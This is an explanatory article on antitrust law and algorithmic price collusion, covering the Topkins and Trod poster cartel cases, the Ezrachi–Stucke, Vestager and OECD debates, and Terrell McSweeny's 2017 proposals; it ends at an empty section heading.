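# Terrell McSweeny and the debate over algorithmic collusion, from the Topkins case to 2026

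## Price-fixing law and the Topkins case, 2013–2016

Terrell McSweeny, a former official of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, served on the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2014 to 2018. In a speech at Oxford, *Algorithms and Coordinated Effects*, McSweeny (2017) joined a dispute over whether pricing software can help competitors keep prices high without an agreement, and what competition authorities could do about it.

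A pricing algorithm is software that sets or recommends a seller's prices, often by applying rules or learned behaviour to competitors' prices. Online sellers use it because there are too many rival prices to follow by hand and changing a price on a web page costs almost nothing.

### Agreement and parallel pricing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, forbids competitors to agree on prices. Parallel pricing, in which competitors charge the same price, is lawful "absent proof of an agreement", as the law firm Arnold & Porter's newsletter *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2022) says in a typical statement of the rule.

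The owners of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road commit a crime if they meet and agree on a price, but not if one raises his price and the other sees it and follows without their ever discussing it. This can look odd, since the customer pays the same either way.

The Justice Department and the FTC explained the official reasoning in the US note for *Algorithms and Collusion*, a 2017 roundtable held by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Competing firms have to respond to one another's prices, and a ban on responding would prohibit price cuts as well as price increases. A court would also have trouble framing an order, because it can tell two firms to stop making deals but can hardly tell them to ignore each other's prices. Its remaining option would be to set the price itself, and the agencies quoted the Supreme Court's warning, from a 2004 case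 about the telephone company Verizon, against making courts "act as central planners".

Economists use the word "collusion" for both explicit and tacit coordination on prices. In explicit collusion, competitors agree, through some form of communication, to raise or hold prices. In tacit collusion, they keep prices high without an agreement, by watching and anticipating one another. Lawyers also call this conscious parallelism or coordinated interaction, and it is generally legal. The American antitrust agencies use "collusion" only for the illegal kind, so an economist and a prosecutor can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether algorithms "collude".

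The boundary is less clear in court than in the definitions. Competitors can break the law by agreeing to follow a common pricing formula, even if they don't agree on a final price. The agreement doesn't have to be express, and a court may infer a common understanding from circumstantial evidence. Such cases had involved computers before. In 1994 the Justice Department settled accusations that six airlines had used a jointly owned booking system to hold what amounted to private conversations about fares.

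Competitors can also reach an agreement without speaking to each other. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, they coordinate through a common third party, the hub, with an understanding that the others will do the same. Lawyers call this shared understanding the rim, and without it there are only separate contracts. In 2000 a federal appeals court found such a conspiracy among toy suppliers, with the retailer Toys "R" Us as the hub. The agencies told the OECD that the same reasoning would apply to competitors who each agreed to use one firm's pricing algorithm knowing that all the others would use it too. If the same competitors bought identical software without knowing about one another's purchases, their prices might align just as closely, but there would probably be no violation.

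The agencies can therefore do little about tacit collusion once it has begun, so they try to prevent it through merger control. Section 7 of the Clayton Act lets them challenge a merger for its coordinated effects, meaning the risk that it will make explicit or tacit collusion easier among the remaining firms. For example, they may be able to block a merger that would reduce the number of competitors from four to three.

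### The charge against David Topkins

A case about wall posters brought pricing algorithms into price-fixing law. David Topkins was a director at a company that prosecutors called only "Company A". The trade publication PYMNTS identified it as Art.com, an online art dealer in Emeryville, California, which had hired him in 2012 after buying his business.

Company A sold posters on Amazon Marketplace, the part of Amazon's site where outside sellers list goods and set their own prices. Amazon typically shows shoppers the cheapest offer first, so a seller can win a sale by charging a few cents less. Company A and other poster sellers used repricing software that anyone could buy. It collected competitors' prices and set the seller's price by rules the seller had chosen.

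Prosecutors described the scheme in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2015), the formal charge of 6 April 2015. Topkins and his co-conspirators discussed the prices of particular posters with other poster sellers and agreed to fix and raise them. They also agreed to adopt specific pricing algorithms to coordinate their price changes. Topkins then wrote code that instructed Company A's software to set prices in line with the agreement. The conspirators kept exchanging information about prices and sales, partly to check whether the algorithms were working and partly to enforce the agreement. The scheme ran from about September 2013 to January 2014.

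Topkins was the Antitrust Division's first criminal case against a conspiracy aimed specifically at e-commerce. Bill Baer, the division's head, said in the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, that the division would not tolerate such conduct whether it occurred in "a smoke-filled room" or through "complex pricing algorithms". The word "complex" overstated the technology, which was off-the-shelf software, and cartel prosecutors of the previous century would have recognised the offence.

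In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015), filed on 30 April, Topkins agreed to plead guilty to one felony count, and both sides stipulated that the scheme had affected $575,000 of commerce. That amount was too small to raise the offence level under the federal sentencing guidelines. After a reduction for accepting responsibility, the guidelines range was 6 to 12 months in prison. The fine was to be one to five per cent of the affected commerce, with a minimum of $20,000, giving a range of $20,000 to $28,750. Prosecutors agreed to recommend the minimum.

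Topkins agreed to cooperate with the wider investigation, and in return the department could ask the judge for a sentence below the guidelines range. The judge could still impose a different sentence, up to the statutory maximum of ten years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *U.S. v. David Topkins* (2015), lists the charge and the plea agreement but no judgment.

### The matching rule

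Neither court document contains the pricing rule, which the agencies described two years later in their note to the OECD. One conspirator programmed his software to find the lowest price offered by any seller outside the conspiracy and to price just below it. Another set his software to match the first conspirator's price.

For example, if an outside seller listed a poster at $10.00, Seller A's software would find that price and list the poster at $9.95, and Seller B's software would match A. If the outsider dropped to $9.00, A and B would both move to $8.95. The two conspirators would still undercut everyone else but no longer compete with each other.

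Without the deal, suppose each program simply undercut the lowest competing price by five cents. If A listed a poster at $9.95, B would drop to $9.90, A to $9.85, and so on. If the poster cost either seller $7.00 to supply and neither would sell below cost, the price would reach $7.00 after 59 cuts. At one cut every 15 minutes, that would take less than 15 hours and save the shopper $2.95.

Real rivals might well stop sooner. The agencies observed that fast automatic repricing shrinks the reward for discounting, both for honest competitors and for cartel members who cheat. Suppose, again with invented figures, that A and B each sell 50 posters a day at $9.95 and earn $147.50 a day above cost. If A cuts its price to $9.90 and takes every sale until B notices the next morning, A earns $290 that day, a gain of $142.50. If B's software matches the cut after fifteen minutes, A gains only about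 $1.50, and from then on each earns $145 a day instead of $147.50.

This helps explain how the poster cartel could run with little attention. The agencies wrote that once the algorithms were in place, the conspiracy was to a large extent "self-executing". But under the rule they described, A's software checked only outsiders' prices, so it would not have matched B's price if B had quietly reprogrammed his own software to undercut A. On this reading, the conspirators needed to spot-check prices, as they did.

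The arithmetic discourages price cuts just as much for a seller who has never spoken to a competitor as for one who has made a secret deal, so it is hard to confine the worry to cartels.

### Trod, Aston and the British decision

In August 2015 a federal grand jury indicted Trod Ltd, a Birmingham company that traded as Buy 4 Less, and its director and part owner, Daniel Aston, over poster sales on Amazon's US marketplace during the same months. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the charges after British police and the FBI searched Trod's headquarters and Aston's home. According to its announcement, *E-Commerce Exec and Online Retailer Charged with Price Fixing Wall Posters*, the conspirators wanted online shoppers to find the same price for the same product.

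Trod went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, in March 2016 and pleaded guilty that August. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), it accepted a $50,000 fine on US sales of at least $175,000. The fine was payable in five instalments, which Aston guaranteed. Aston remained a fugitive until his arrest in Spain in May 2018. He pleaded guilty on 17 January 2019 and was sentenced to six months in prison, as reported in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Pleads Guilty to Price Fixing; Sentenced to Six Months*. His time in a Spanish jail counted towards all but ten days of the sentence, according to MLex's *Poster price-fixer agrees with DOJ's six-month prison term request* (2019).

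The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) meanwhile pursued Trod in a civil case over a similar deal with a different partner, as Digital Business Lawyer (2017) pointed out. The deal, with the Sheffield poster company GB eye, covered Amazon's UK site from March 2011 to July 2015. The CMA's case page, *Online sales of posters and frames*, records a fine of £163,371 for Trod in August 2016 and no fine for GB eye, which had reported the cartel. It also records Aston's undertaking that December not to act as a director of any UK company for five years.

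The British case is the more instructive of the two because the CMA's full decision, *Case 50223* (2016), quotes the conspirators' emails at length. GB eye was both Trod's wholesale supplier and its competitor, and Trod had complained for months that GB eye was undercutting it on Amazon. In March 2011 a GB eye employee competed less hard on price to placate Trod, and daily orders fell from 416 one Monday to 231 the next. He wanted a less costly solution, so he and a senior figure at Trod agreed not to undercut each other. He told his colleagues that the plan was to "put prices up and share the sales".

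GB eye first carried out its side of the deal by hand, on a trial batch of 30 products, but it had far too many listings to continue that way. By mid-April it had bought repricing software, and the employee reported that GB eye's prices matched Trod's on 99 per cent of listings. The software normally undercut the cheapest competitor by 25 pence, but a rule that identified Trod by its seller number made it match Trod whenever Trod was cheapest. If Trod charged £3.99 and nobody charged less, GB eye charged £3.99. If another seller charged £3.75, GB eye could undercut that seller, and therefore Trod, without breaking the deal. Trod used different software with an "ignore list", which exempted GB eye from Trod's usual undercutting.

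The CMA found no emails about the arrangement dated between September 2013 and March 2015, and the GB eye employee suggested that such gaps may simply have meant that everything was working. Even with the software, people still had to settle some of the terms. In June 2011 the man at Trod complained that GB eye's mini posters were too cheap, and the employee offered to raise the maximum price in his software.

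People also had to fix the software when it failed. In August 2012 the matching rule stopped working. GB eye said this was because Amazon had changed its systems and the software could no longer recognise Trod. GB eye's program went back to undercutting. Weeks of accusations followed, and on 29 September the man at Trod wrote, "Prices are collapsing now". If he was right, the two programs competed once the rule was gone, as in the worked example above. In early October GB eye's employee set his software to match the lowest price on the site, from any seller, until he could find a lasting fix.

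GB eye's software supplier helped configure the program. The CMA considered investigating whether the supplier had facilitated the cartel, but decided this was not a priority. The case therefore leaves open how much a supplier must do to be liable for facilitating a cartel.

McSweeny and Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, both drew on the poster cases in 2017. The cases are solid evidence that software can carry out a cartel and, for long stretches, largely run it, but they don't show whether software can form one. In both countries people agreed to fix prices first and then configured programs to keep to the agreement, so prosecutors needed no new law. In their note to the OECD, the American agencies assumed that humans write the pricing rules, and they set aside artificial intelligence that might go beyond its programming as "too speculative to consider at this time".

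## The warnings of Ezrachi and Stucke, Vestager and the OECD, 2015–2017

When the American agencies set artificial intelligence aside as too speculative, the law professors Ariel Ezrachi of the University of Oxford and Maurice Stucke of the University of Tennessee had been writing about it for two years. They first described tacit collusion by software in a 2015 paper, *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*, and developed the idea in their book *Virtual Competition* (2016). Their writings drove much of the official debate that followed, according to Wolters Kluwer's *OECD Workshop Addresses Algorithms and Collusion Issues*. Their paper for the OECD's June 2017 roundtable, *Algorithmic Collusion*, restated the argument and proposed some remedies.

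### Four scenarios

Ezrachi and Stucke's scenarios range from software that implements a cartel's agreement to software that could produce collusive prices without a cartel. In the simplest, which they called the "messenger", people agree on prices and use a program to carry out the agreement, as Topkins did. They saw nothing legally unusual in this.

In their "hub and spoke" scenario, competitors hand their pricing to the same supplier or draw on the same pool of data. Each may have its own good reason to do so, because a supplier with many clients can train a better program than one firm could afford. But one program then guides all their prices. Ezrachi and Stucke pointed to petrol stations in Rotterdam that used software from a Danish company, a2i Systems. The *Wall Street Journal* had found that the stations' prices sometimes rose and fell together within a few hours. This could mean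 that the stations were coordinating, or just that they were responding to the same changes in demand.

In the "predictable agent" scenario, each firm uses its own software, with no common supplier. The software monitors competitors and instantly matches any price cut. The firms never communicate, but each knows that a discount would win it almost no customers, so each programs its software to keep prices high.

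In the last scenario, a firm sets a self-learning algorithm to maximise profit, and the algorithm learns by trial and error that the firm earns more if it doesn't undercut its rivals. It may be impossible to work out afterwards how the algorithm arrived at this strategy, and Ezrachi and Stucke asked how far the firm could be liable for a strategy that no human had chosen.

They had little direct evidence for this last possibility. They cited programs that had beaten champions at poker and Go, and an experiment at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which pairs of learning agents played simple games. The agents became aggressive when resources were scarce but learned to cooperate in a hunting game where cooperation earned higher rewards. The hunting game differs considerably from a market, where a seller can gain by undercutting the others until they react.

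### Which markets?

Ezrachi and Stucke wrote that algorithmic tacit collusion "will not affect every (or even most) markets". They expected it where a few firms sell similar goods at prices that software can monitor, and where the firms can quickly punish any firm that offers a discount. The market must also have high barriers to entry, since new sellers would otherwise undercut the high price. Sales should be small and frequent, and no buyer should be powerful enough to tempt a seller into a special deal.

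Few markets met these conditions before firms used pricing software. According to one maxim among economists, tacit collusion is common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. Ezrachi and Stucke weren't sure that the maxim was true, but they argued that software could extend tacit collusion to markets with five or six large firms. A program can detect and match a discount within seconds, and neither anger nor fear of prison affects its pricing.

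Their main evidence came from three places where governments had made petrol stations publish their prices online to help drivers find cheap fuel.

In Chile, petrol stations had to post their prices on a government website from February 2012, and their margins rose by 10 per cent on average. Margins rose most in poorer areas, where drivers compared prices little or not at all, and rose least, or sometimes fell, in richer areas where drivers compared prices more.

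In Germany, five companies sold about 65 per cent of fuel. Station owners drove past competitors several times a day to note their prices. When Aral began a round of price increases, Shell followed exactly three hours later in 90 per cent of cases. After the government required stations to report price changes in real time, petrol prices rose by 1.2 to 3.3 euro cents a litre and diesel by about 2 cents, compared with a control group.

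In Perth, Australia, a 2001 scheme called Fuelwatch required six large sellers to submit the next day's prices by 2 pm and keep them fixed for 24 hours. Each seller could see the others' prices for the next day from 2.30 pm. After 2010 the market leader, BP, began raising its prices on Thursdays, and its competitors gradually joined in. Within two years the Thursday increase was routine. Economists who studied the scheme estimated that the firms took 12 years to develop a stable collusive pattern.

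These studies are decent evidence that published prices can help five or six firms charge more. They are much weaker evidence about algorithms, because the change in each place was to a disclosure rule, and Ezrachi and Stucke had to ask readers to imagine the effect of adding pricing software. Perth is an especially poor example for an argument about speed, because its stations learned to coordinate even though they could change prices only once a day.

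The closest thing to evidence about a real pricing program came from a2i Systems. One of its clients, OK Benzin, had about 700 fuel stations and a quarter of the Danish retail market, and wanted to make price wars cheaper or avoid them. In a trial reported by the *Wall Street Journal*, stations that used a2i's software averaged 5 per cent higher margins than a control group. But a2i's chief executive attributed the company's results to "making margin on people who don't care", which sounds more like price discrimination than collusion.

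### Why reaction time matters

The OECD's secretariat expressed the argument about speed as a formula in its background paper for the roundtable. The formula compared what a firm earns by keeping its price high with what it earns by undercutting its rivals until they respond.

A simple case shows how this works. Suppose *n* equal sellers offer identical goods and share the profit from a high price. If one of them cuts its price slightly, it takes the whole market and earns *n* times its usual profit. After a time *t* the others notice and respond, and from then on competition wipes out everyone's profit. Let *r* be the discount rate, which measures how much less a firm values profit the longer it has to wait for it. The secretariat's condition for high prices to hold then becomes:

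1 − e^(−rt) ≤ 1/n

The left side is the fraction of a steady profit stream's present value that arrives before the other firms respond. A firm that cuts its price earns *n* times as much until they respond and nothing afterwards, so the cut is profitable only if that fraction is larger than 1/*n*.

If six sellers each earn $100,000 a year at a high price and the discount rate is 1 a year, keeping that price forever is worth $100,000 today to each of them. A seller that cuts its price makes about $133,000 if the others take three months to respond. That is more than it would make by keeping the high price, so high prices collapse. If the others respond within an hour, the price-cutter makes only about $68, and high prices hold.

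The result depends heavily on the discount rate. At a rate of 1, a firm values a dollar due in a year at only 37 cents, which makes sense only if it is desperate for cash or expects the market to be upended soon. At a more ordinary rate of 0.1, six sellers would keep their prices high even if each took 21 months to respond to a cut. By this calculation, six reasonably patient firms hardly need computers to collude. If firms respond within an hour, high prices should hold among more than 8,000 equal sellers even at a rate of 1, which is hard to believe.

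So something other than slow reactions must usually keep prices down. The formula shows when firms would want to keep a high price they already have, but not how they would reach one. The secretariat likewise noted that collusion won't necessarily happen just because it could last. Each firm may wait for another to raise its price first, or prefer to stay out of the collusion and profit from the others' high prices. The secretariat also conceded that real markets are rarely perfectly transparent and that retaliation is rarely instant.

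It was also unsure about the overall effect of algorithms on collusion. Algorithms make prices more visible and reactions faster, and both help collusion. But they also encourage innovation and can give some firms lower costs than others, which makes collusion harder to sustain.

The European Commission questioned other assumptions in its note to the OECD. Online shoppers may not treat identical products as interchangeable, because they also care about delivery and the seller's reputation. A firm can't punish a discounter with a price war if it has no spare capacity to serve the extra customers. A firm may also prefer low prices if they bring in far more sales. The first objection mostly doesn't apply to petrol, which is one reason not to generalise too freely from petrol stations.

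Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the FTC, called the discussion "a bit alarmist". Ezrachi and Stucke replied that firms were already using such software, in some cases to avoid price wars. They added that her position would be easier to understand if the American economy were robustly competitive, but growing evidence indicated that its markets were becoming more concentrated.

### Proposed remedies

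Ezrachi and Stucke doubted that authorities could rely on inspecting the software. A firm might submit one program and use another, or the program might change after the inspection. If the software used a neural network, which learns through many layers of simple connected units, inspectors might be unable to work out what it would do.

Ezrachi and Stucke proposed a "collusion incubator". An authority would collect pricing programs and data from an industry and build a simulation in which the programs responded as the real ones did. It could then add a new competitor, slow down price changes or hide some information, and see which changes made prices fall. Ezrachi and Stucke admitted that the simulation would go out of date as firms changed their programs, but it would still let an authority test a remedy before imposing it.

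Some of the remedies needed to be tested. One was to limit how often sellers could change prices, so that a discounter could win customers before the others matched it. Ezrachi and Stucke noted that Austria and Western Australia already had such limits for petrol. But Western Australia's limit of one change a day is part of Fuelwatch, the scheme they had used as an example of tacit collusion in Perth.

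They also considered a rule that would delay only price increases, but saw that it could backfire. A large firm could undercut a small discounter, which would then be stuck with its low price or have to cut it further. If the discounter foresaw this, it might never offer the discount.

Another idea was to hide prices from competitors but not from customers. A driver's app would announce that she needed petrol, and nearby stations would each send her an offer that the others could not see. But a station that knew enough about her could work out the smallest discount she would accept. Ezrachi and Stucke feared that firms would keep the posted price high for loyal customers while saving personal discounts for the profitable customers they wanted to attract.

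The Commission, however, regarded personalised prices as, in effect, secret discounts, which could undermine tacit collusion. They were also still rare, with only 2 per cent of the retailers in its survey reporting them.

### Vestager's speech and the Commission's position

Vestager spoke about algorithms on 16 March 2017 at a conference held by Germany's competition authority in Berlin. She was less worried about independent machines than Ezrachi and Stucke were. She said the idea of automated systems reaching a meeting of minds was "still science fiction", according to Out-Law News' *Concern over collusion through algorithms raised by EU competition regulator*.

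Vestager was much firmer about the firms that used pricing algorithms. She said they could not escape responsibility "by hiding behind a computer program" and had to practise antitrust "compliance by design", which means building pricing software so that it doesn't collude. She also warned of higher fines for cartels that used software to enforce their deals more strictly (Crofts and Newman, 2017, *Vestager warns of pricing algorithms' antitrust impact*). The Commission later explained that it could increase a fine when firms had implemented an agreement "rigorously", and that monitoring prices by algorithm could count as rigorous.

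On the day of the speech the Commission also launched an anonymous messaging system for whistleblowers, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU Antitrust Enforcement 2.0* (2017). The system could help the Commission catch cartels like the poster sellers', but would be of little use if programs had learned to keep prices high without anyone at the firms realising.

Vestager has sometimes seemed more alarmed than she was. She said she didn't think enforcers "need to be suspicious of everyone who uses an automated system for pricing", only that they need to be alert, according to PYMNTS's *EU Vestager warns against using algorithms for price collusion*. When Ezrachi and Stucke quoted this sentence to the OECD, they left out "I don't think", which reversed its meaning.

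The Commission's inquiry into online shopping measured how common such software was. Of the retailers that responded, 53 per cent tracked competitors' prices online. Of those, 67 per cent used software to do it, and 78 per cent of the software users then adjusted their own prices. About 28 per cent of all the retailers that responded therefore tracked prices with software and then adjusted their own. That is enough to make automated monitoring an ordinary business practice, though some of these retailers may have changed their prices by hand.

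EU law gives the Commission slightly more room than American prosecutors have. It also forbids "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate instead of competing but stop short of an agreement. The *Eturas* case of 2016 shows how this can apply to software. Several Lithuanian travel agencies used the same online booking system, and its administrator sent some of them a message proposing to limit discounts to 3 per cent. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. The European Court of Justice focused on the message rather than the software that put the limit into effect. It held that there would be a concerted practice if the agencies were proved to have known about the message.

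The Commission saw little it could do without a message or some other contact, and it gave two reasons for not changing the law on tacit collusion. First, European courts had long held that firms may "adapt themselves intelligently" to what their competitors do. A program that monitors and independently analyzes another firm's prices is not obviously communicating, although the Commission didn't rule out that some future kind of interaction might qualify. Second, like the American agencies, it said a ban on tacit collusion would need a workable rule that didn't amount to regulating prices. The Commission preferred to keep using merger control and to stop manufacturers from dictating shop prices, since a retailer's software may copy a dictated price and spread it to other shops.

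### The OECD roundtable

The OECD's secretariat sorted algorithms into four types by the role they might play in collusion. The table lists each type with the secretariat's 2017 view of its legal position.

| Type | What it does | Example | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Tracks competitors' prices and punishes discounts | A program starts a price war when a cartel member cheats | Illegal as part of the cartel |
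| Parallel | Makes prices move together | Competitors use the same program, or copy a leader's prices in real time | Illegal if competitors agree to share a program, otherwise unclear |
| Signalling | Proposes a price increase without a conversation | A firm changes its price briefly at night, when competitors' programs will notice but few customers will | Unclear |
| Self-learning | Finds profitable prices by trial and error | Competing programs each learn not to undercut | Probably beyond the existing rules if there is no contact between firms |

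Signalling offers a way around the problem that the formula leaves open. A firm that raises its price to invite others to follow normally loses customers while it waits for them to respond. If the increase lasts only a few moments in the middle of the night, the firm loses almost no sales, and the firms' programs can repeat the exchange until they settle on a price.

The secretariat suggested that authorities study markets where algorithms were common and look more closely at some mergers. They might examine coordinated effects when a merger would leave three or even four competitors, not only when it would leave two.

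It was warier of regulation. A legal maximum price could give sellers an obvious price to converge on, and a compulsory delay could block price cuts as well as increases. Rules on how firms design their programs seemed less harmful. For example, a program might have to ignore a single competitor's latest price change but could still respond to the industry average. Somebody would still have to check that firms obeyed these rules.

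The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018) reports that participants at the 23 June 2017 meeting agreed that existing law could deal with a cartel that used software, but disagreed about whether the law had a gap concerning tacit collusion. Some wanted to reconsider basic concepts such as agreement, while others thought that nobody yet knew how big the problem was. Authorities were advised to act cautiously, change policy gradually and share what they learned. The secretariat had found no empirical evidence of how algorithms affected actual prices, and it knew of no case in which self-learning programs had colluded on their own.

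## McSweeny's position in 2017

Five months before the OECD roundtable, McSweeny was talking about programs that might collude on their own. *Policing the Digital Cartels* (Lynch 2017), a *Financial Times* article of 9 January, quoted her on the "velocity of decision-making that isn't really human" in pricing software. She added that economists' models assume human incentives and human ideas of rationality, so some of what economists had learned might not apply in these markets. Ezrachi and Stucke quoted the remark in their OECD paper.

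Lynch placed McSweeny "at the forefront of those raising alarms" when most regulators saw algorithmic collusion as a future problem. McSweeny predicted more cases like the one against Topkins. She also asked what would happen if machines realised that it paid to raise prices together, quickly and without deviating, but offered no answer.

### The Oxford speech

McSweeny returned to the subject on 22 May, at the Oxford competition law centre that Ezrachi directed. She began by defending algorithms, saying that an autopilot had helped to fly her to England and that more data and faster reactions are good in most activities. She thought pricing was less straightforward, because software could make cartels more effective, help firms coordinate without an agreement, and make price discrimination easier.

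McSweeny anticipated the objection that Topkins had committed ordinary price fixing, which was already illegal. She replied that software might make price fixing more frequent and harder to detect. Members of a cartel have to catch cheats, adjust to changes in the market and hide from the authorities. If software does the first two jobs, the members need fewer conversations and leave less evidence. The gap of about 18 months in the British poster cartel's emails fits this account. But software may also make a cartel easier to prove once investigators have the program. GB eye's software contained a rule that singled out Trod by its seller number, which would have been hard to explain innocently.

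McSweeny drew two scenarios of coordination without an agreement from *Virtual Competition*. In the first, competitors use the same software supplier. In the second, their separate programs drift towards higher prices on their own. She called these concerns "still largely theoretical" but "not fanciful", and cited an economic model and a group of petrol stations in support.

### Salcedo's model

The model came from Bruno Salcedo's 2015 paper *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*. In it, several firms set prices by algorithm, and each can eventually "decode" the others' algorithms, learning the rules as well as the prices they produce. Salcedo found that prices could then come close to monopoly levels.

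An invented example shows why decoding matters. Two sellers offer the same poster, which costs them $7.00, and split 100 sales a day. Competition has pushed the price down to $7.10, so each earns $5 a day. At $9.95 each would earn $147.50, but neither wants to raise its price first, since it would lose every sale until the other followed. If Seller B can read Seller A's program and finds that it matches B's price, up or down, within fifteen minutes, B can raise its price to $9.95 and lose only about five cents of profit before A follows. B also knows that it would gain very little by undercutting A later.

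A program that competitors can read therefore works like a promise, provided its owner can't rewrite it as soon as they act on it. The OECD secretariat's formula left open how firms reach a high price in the first place, and readable programs are one way they can do so.

Firms normally keep their pricing programs secret, so this looks like a strong assumption. Salcedo addressed part of this objection with a version of the model in which firms could mask their algorithms but chose not to. In the example, too, A gains by letting B see the rule.

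But competitors can't always understand a program, even when a firm wants them to. Sometimes they can work out its rule from prices alone. In 2011 two Amazon sellers of a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, each set their price as a multiple of the other's. Profnath charged 0.9983 times Bordeebook's price, and Bordeebook charged 1.270589 times Profnath's. The price rose by about 27 per cent a round until it peaked at $23,698,655.93 (Mazumdar 2022, *Algorithmic Collusion: Reviving Section 5 of the FTC Act*). The biologist Michael Eisen, who had no access to either program, worked out both rules from the prices and described them on his blog.

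A fixed multiple is about the easiest rule to decode, while a self-learning algorithm that weighs many variables and keeps changing would be much harder. Salcedo's result therefore seems more relevant to simple software like that in the poster cases than to the machines McSweeny had asked about in January.

### The Danish petrol stations and price discrimination

McSweeny's real-world example was the a2i Systems trial at the Danish petrol company OK, which had hired a2i in 2011 after a decade-long price war. The 5 per cent gain would add half a cent to a margin of 10 cents a litre, for example.

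OK broke no antitrust law merely by using the software, and McSweeny said it was hard to know without more information whether the higher margins came from coordination. They might have come from price discrimination by a single firm. If the stations were coordinating, nearby competitors would probably have raised their prices too and kept them there. With price discrimination, OK would have charged more where drivers didn't shop around and less where they did. An average margin doesn't show which of these happened. McSweeny concluded only that the software appeared to have changed pricing in certain European petrol markets.

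McSweeny didn't regard price discrimination as always harmful. In her example, a cinema must spend $20 to show a film that Hannah would pay $14 to see and Emily $8. The cinema would take in $14 if it charged $14 a ticket and $16 if it charged $8, so no single price would cover the cost, and it wouldn't show the film. Charging Hannah $14 and Emily $8 would bring in $22. But some customers pay more because they have no practical alternative, however much they care about the price. She expected algorithms to increase price discrimination and thought the effect on consumers would depend on the market and the algorithm.

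### Why firms compete

McSweeny observed in the speech that competition is vigorous in many markets that look vulnerable to coordination. She attributed this largely to firms' collective failure to solve the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they cooperated.

Suppose two sellers can each charge $10 or $9 for a poster that costs them $7, and customers buy 100 a day from whoever is cheaper, or 50 from each if the prices match. If both charge $10, each earns $150 a day. If only one cuts to $9, it earns $200 and the other earns nothing. If both charge $9, each earns $100. Each seller is better off at $9 whatever the other does, so both end up with $100 instead of $150, and customers save a dollar a poster.

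McSweeny said that antitrust law encourages this failure and that executives who "solve" the dilemma by colluding can go to jail. Software might solve it without illegal collusion, which would benefit the firms at their customers' expense.

The dilemma describes a single round, but real firms set prices repeatedly, and a firm that expects others to match its discount has a reason not to offer one. Firms often compete anyway, which McSweeny attributed to human limitations. That explanation makes her January remark more precise. Under the OECD secretariat's formula, patient firms that calculate perfectly should be able to keep prices high in almost any market. People evidently don't do this, but software might behave more like the firms in the formula.

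McSweeny gave no evidence, however, that prices stay down because of human limitations. In *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?*, a speech given the next day, Ohlhausen (2017) listed other obstacles to coordination: firms sell different products, have different costs or make sales too rarely. If these obstacles matter most, faster and cleverer pricing would have much less effect than McSweeny feared.

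The poster cases partly support McSweeny on this point. Salil Mehra, a law professor at Temple University, told Lynch that posters should have been a poor candidate for price fixing because they vary a great deal, sales were infrequent, and following every seller's prices by hand would have taken too long. Software made the monitoring possible. But the poster sellers also had an agreement, and McSweeny's second concern was about software that could work without one.

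### What she proposed

McSweeny ruled out a ban on pricing algorithms and compared their contribution to the economy with that of the printing press. Firms are supposed to respond to changes in the market, and algorithms usually help them do it better.

Her main proposal was that enforcers "may need to consider" a more aggressive approach to coordinated effects in merger review if algorithms proved to make coordination easier under certain conditions. She didn't say what this would involve. One possibility is that the agencies would challenge a merger they might otherwise allow, such as one that reduced six online sellers to five, if all six used software that matched discounts within minutes.

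McSweeny wanted researchers to find out whether algorithms were already producing coordinated effects, and whether more autonomous programs tended to reach collusive outcomes without being programmed to. She was confident that enforcement practices would have to change, since officials needed to understand how the software worked in particular markets. The FTC had already created an office with technologists and computer scientists, which she called a first step.

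Merger review can stop a market from becoming more concentrated, but it doesn't help when three petrol companies have no plans to merge and their pricing programs have stopped undercutting one another.

### The article with Brian O'Dea

In October 2017, McSweeny and O'Dea wrote that Section 5 of the FTC Act "may be the only current tool" against individual instances of algorithmic collusion. Their article, *The Implications of Algorithmic Pricing*, appeared in *Antitrust*, a magazine of the American Bar Association.

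The argument for using Section 5 is that it bans "unfair methods of competition" without requiring an agreement, as the Sherman Act does, or a merger, as the Clayton Act's merger provision does. Mazumdar explains that the FTC can also use it against one firm acting alone, such as a firm that invites a competitor to fix prices and gets no reply.

The word "may" was prudent, because the FTC lost a series of appeals in the 1980s when it tried to extend Section 5 beyond the Sherman Act. The American agencies cited one of these defeats, *Boise Cascade* (1980), in their note to the OECD. That case concerned parallel use of a pricing formula, and the court found no liability because there was evidence that prices still varied with market forces. A common pricing algorithm is also a formula, so the FTC would probably need good evidence of its effect on prices.

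After these losses the FTC largely stopped bringing price-fixing cases under Section 5 alone. In 2015, when McSweeny was already a commissioner, it adopted a policy of being less likely to use Section 5 alone where the Sherman or Clayton Act was enough to address the harm. The policy still left room to use Section 5 against algorithmic tacit collusion, which those laws may not be enough to address.

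Section 5 doesn't solve the problem of remedies, though. An order to ignore competitors' prices would be as unworkable under it as under the Sherman Act. The FTC could perhaps forbid a particular feature, such as a rule that matches one named competitor's prices, but a self-learning algorithm might not contain such a rule.

McSweeny and O'Dea also applied their concern about price discrimination to mergers. If a firm can charge a particular group more, the agencies can treat sales to that group as a separate market. The group might even be defined by politics, such as buyers of "politically liberal" products, though McSweeny and O'Dea conceded that this might sound odd.

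Suppose a seller with 1,000 customers wants to merge with a competitor that is the second choice of 125 of them, or 12.5 per cent. That share doesn't look alarming, but 80 of the 125 belong to a group of only 100 customers. If software can identify that group, the merged firm can raise prices for those 100 alone, most of whom have lost their best alternative. McSweeny and O'Dea warned that this kind of harm could be missed in firm-wide figures. They also recognised that investigations would cost both sides more, and that dividing customers into smaller markets would make it more likely that a merger harmed somebody in at least one of them.

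### Ohlhausen and the American agencies

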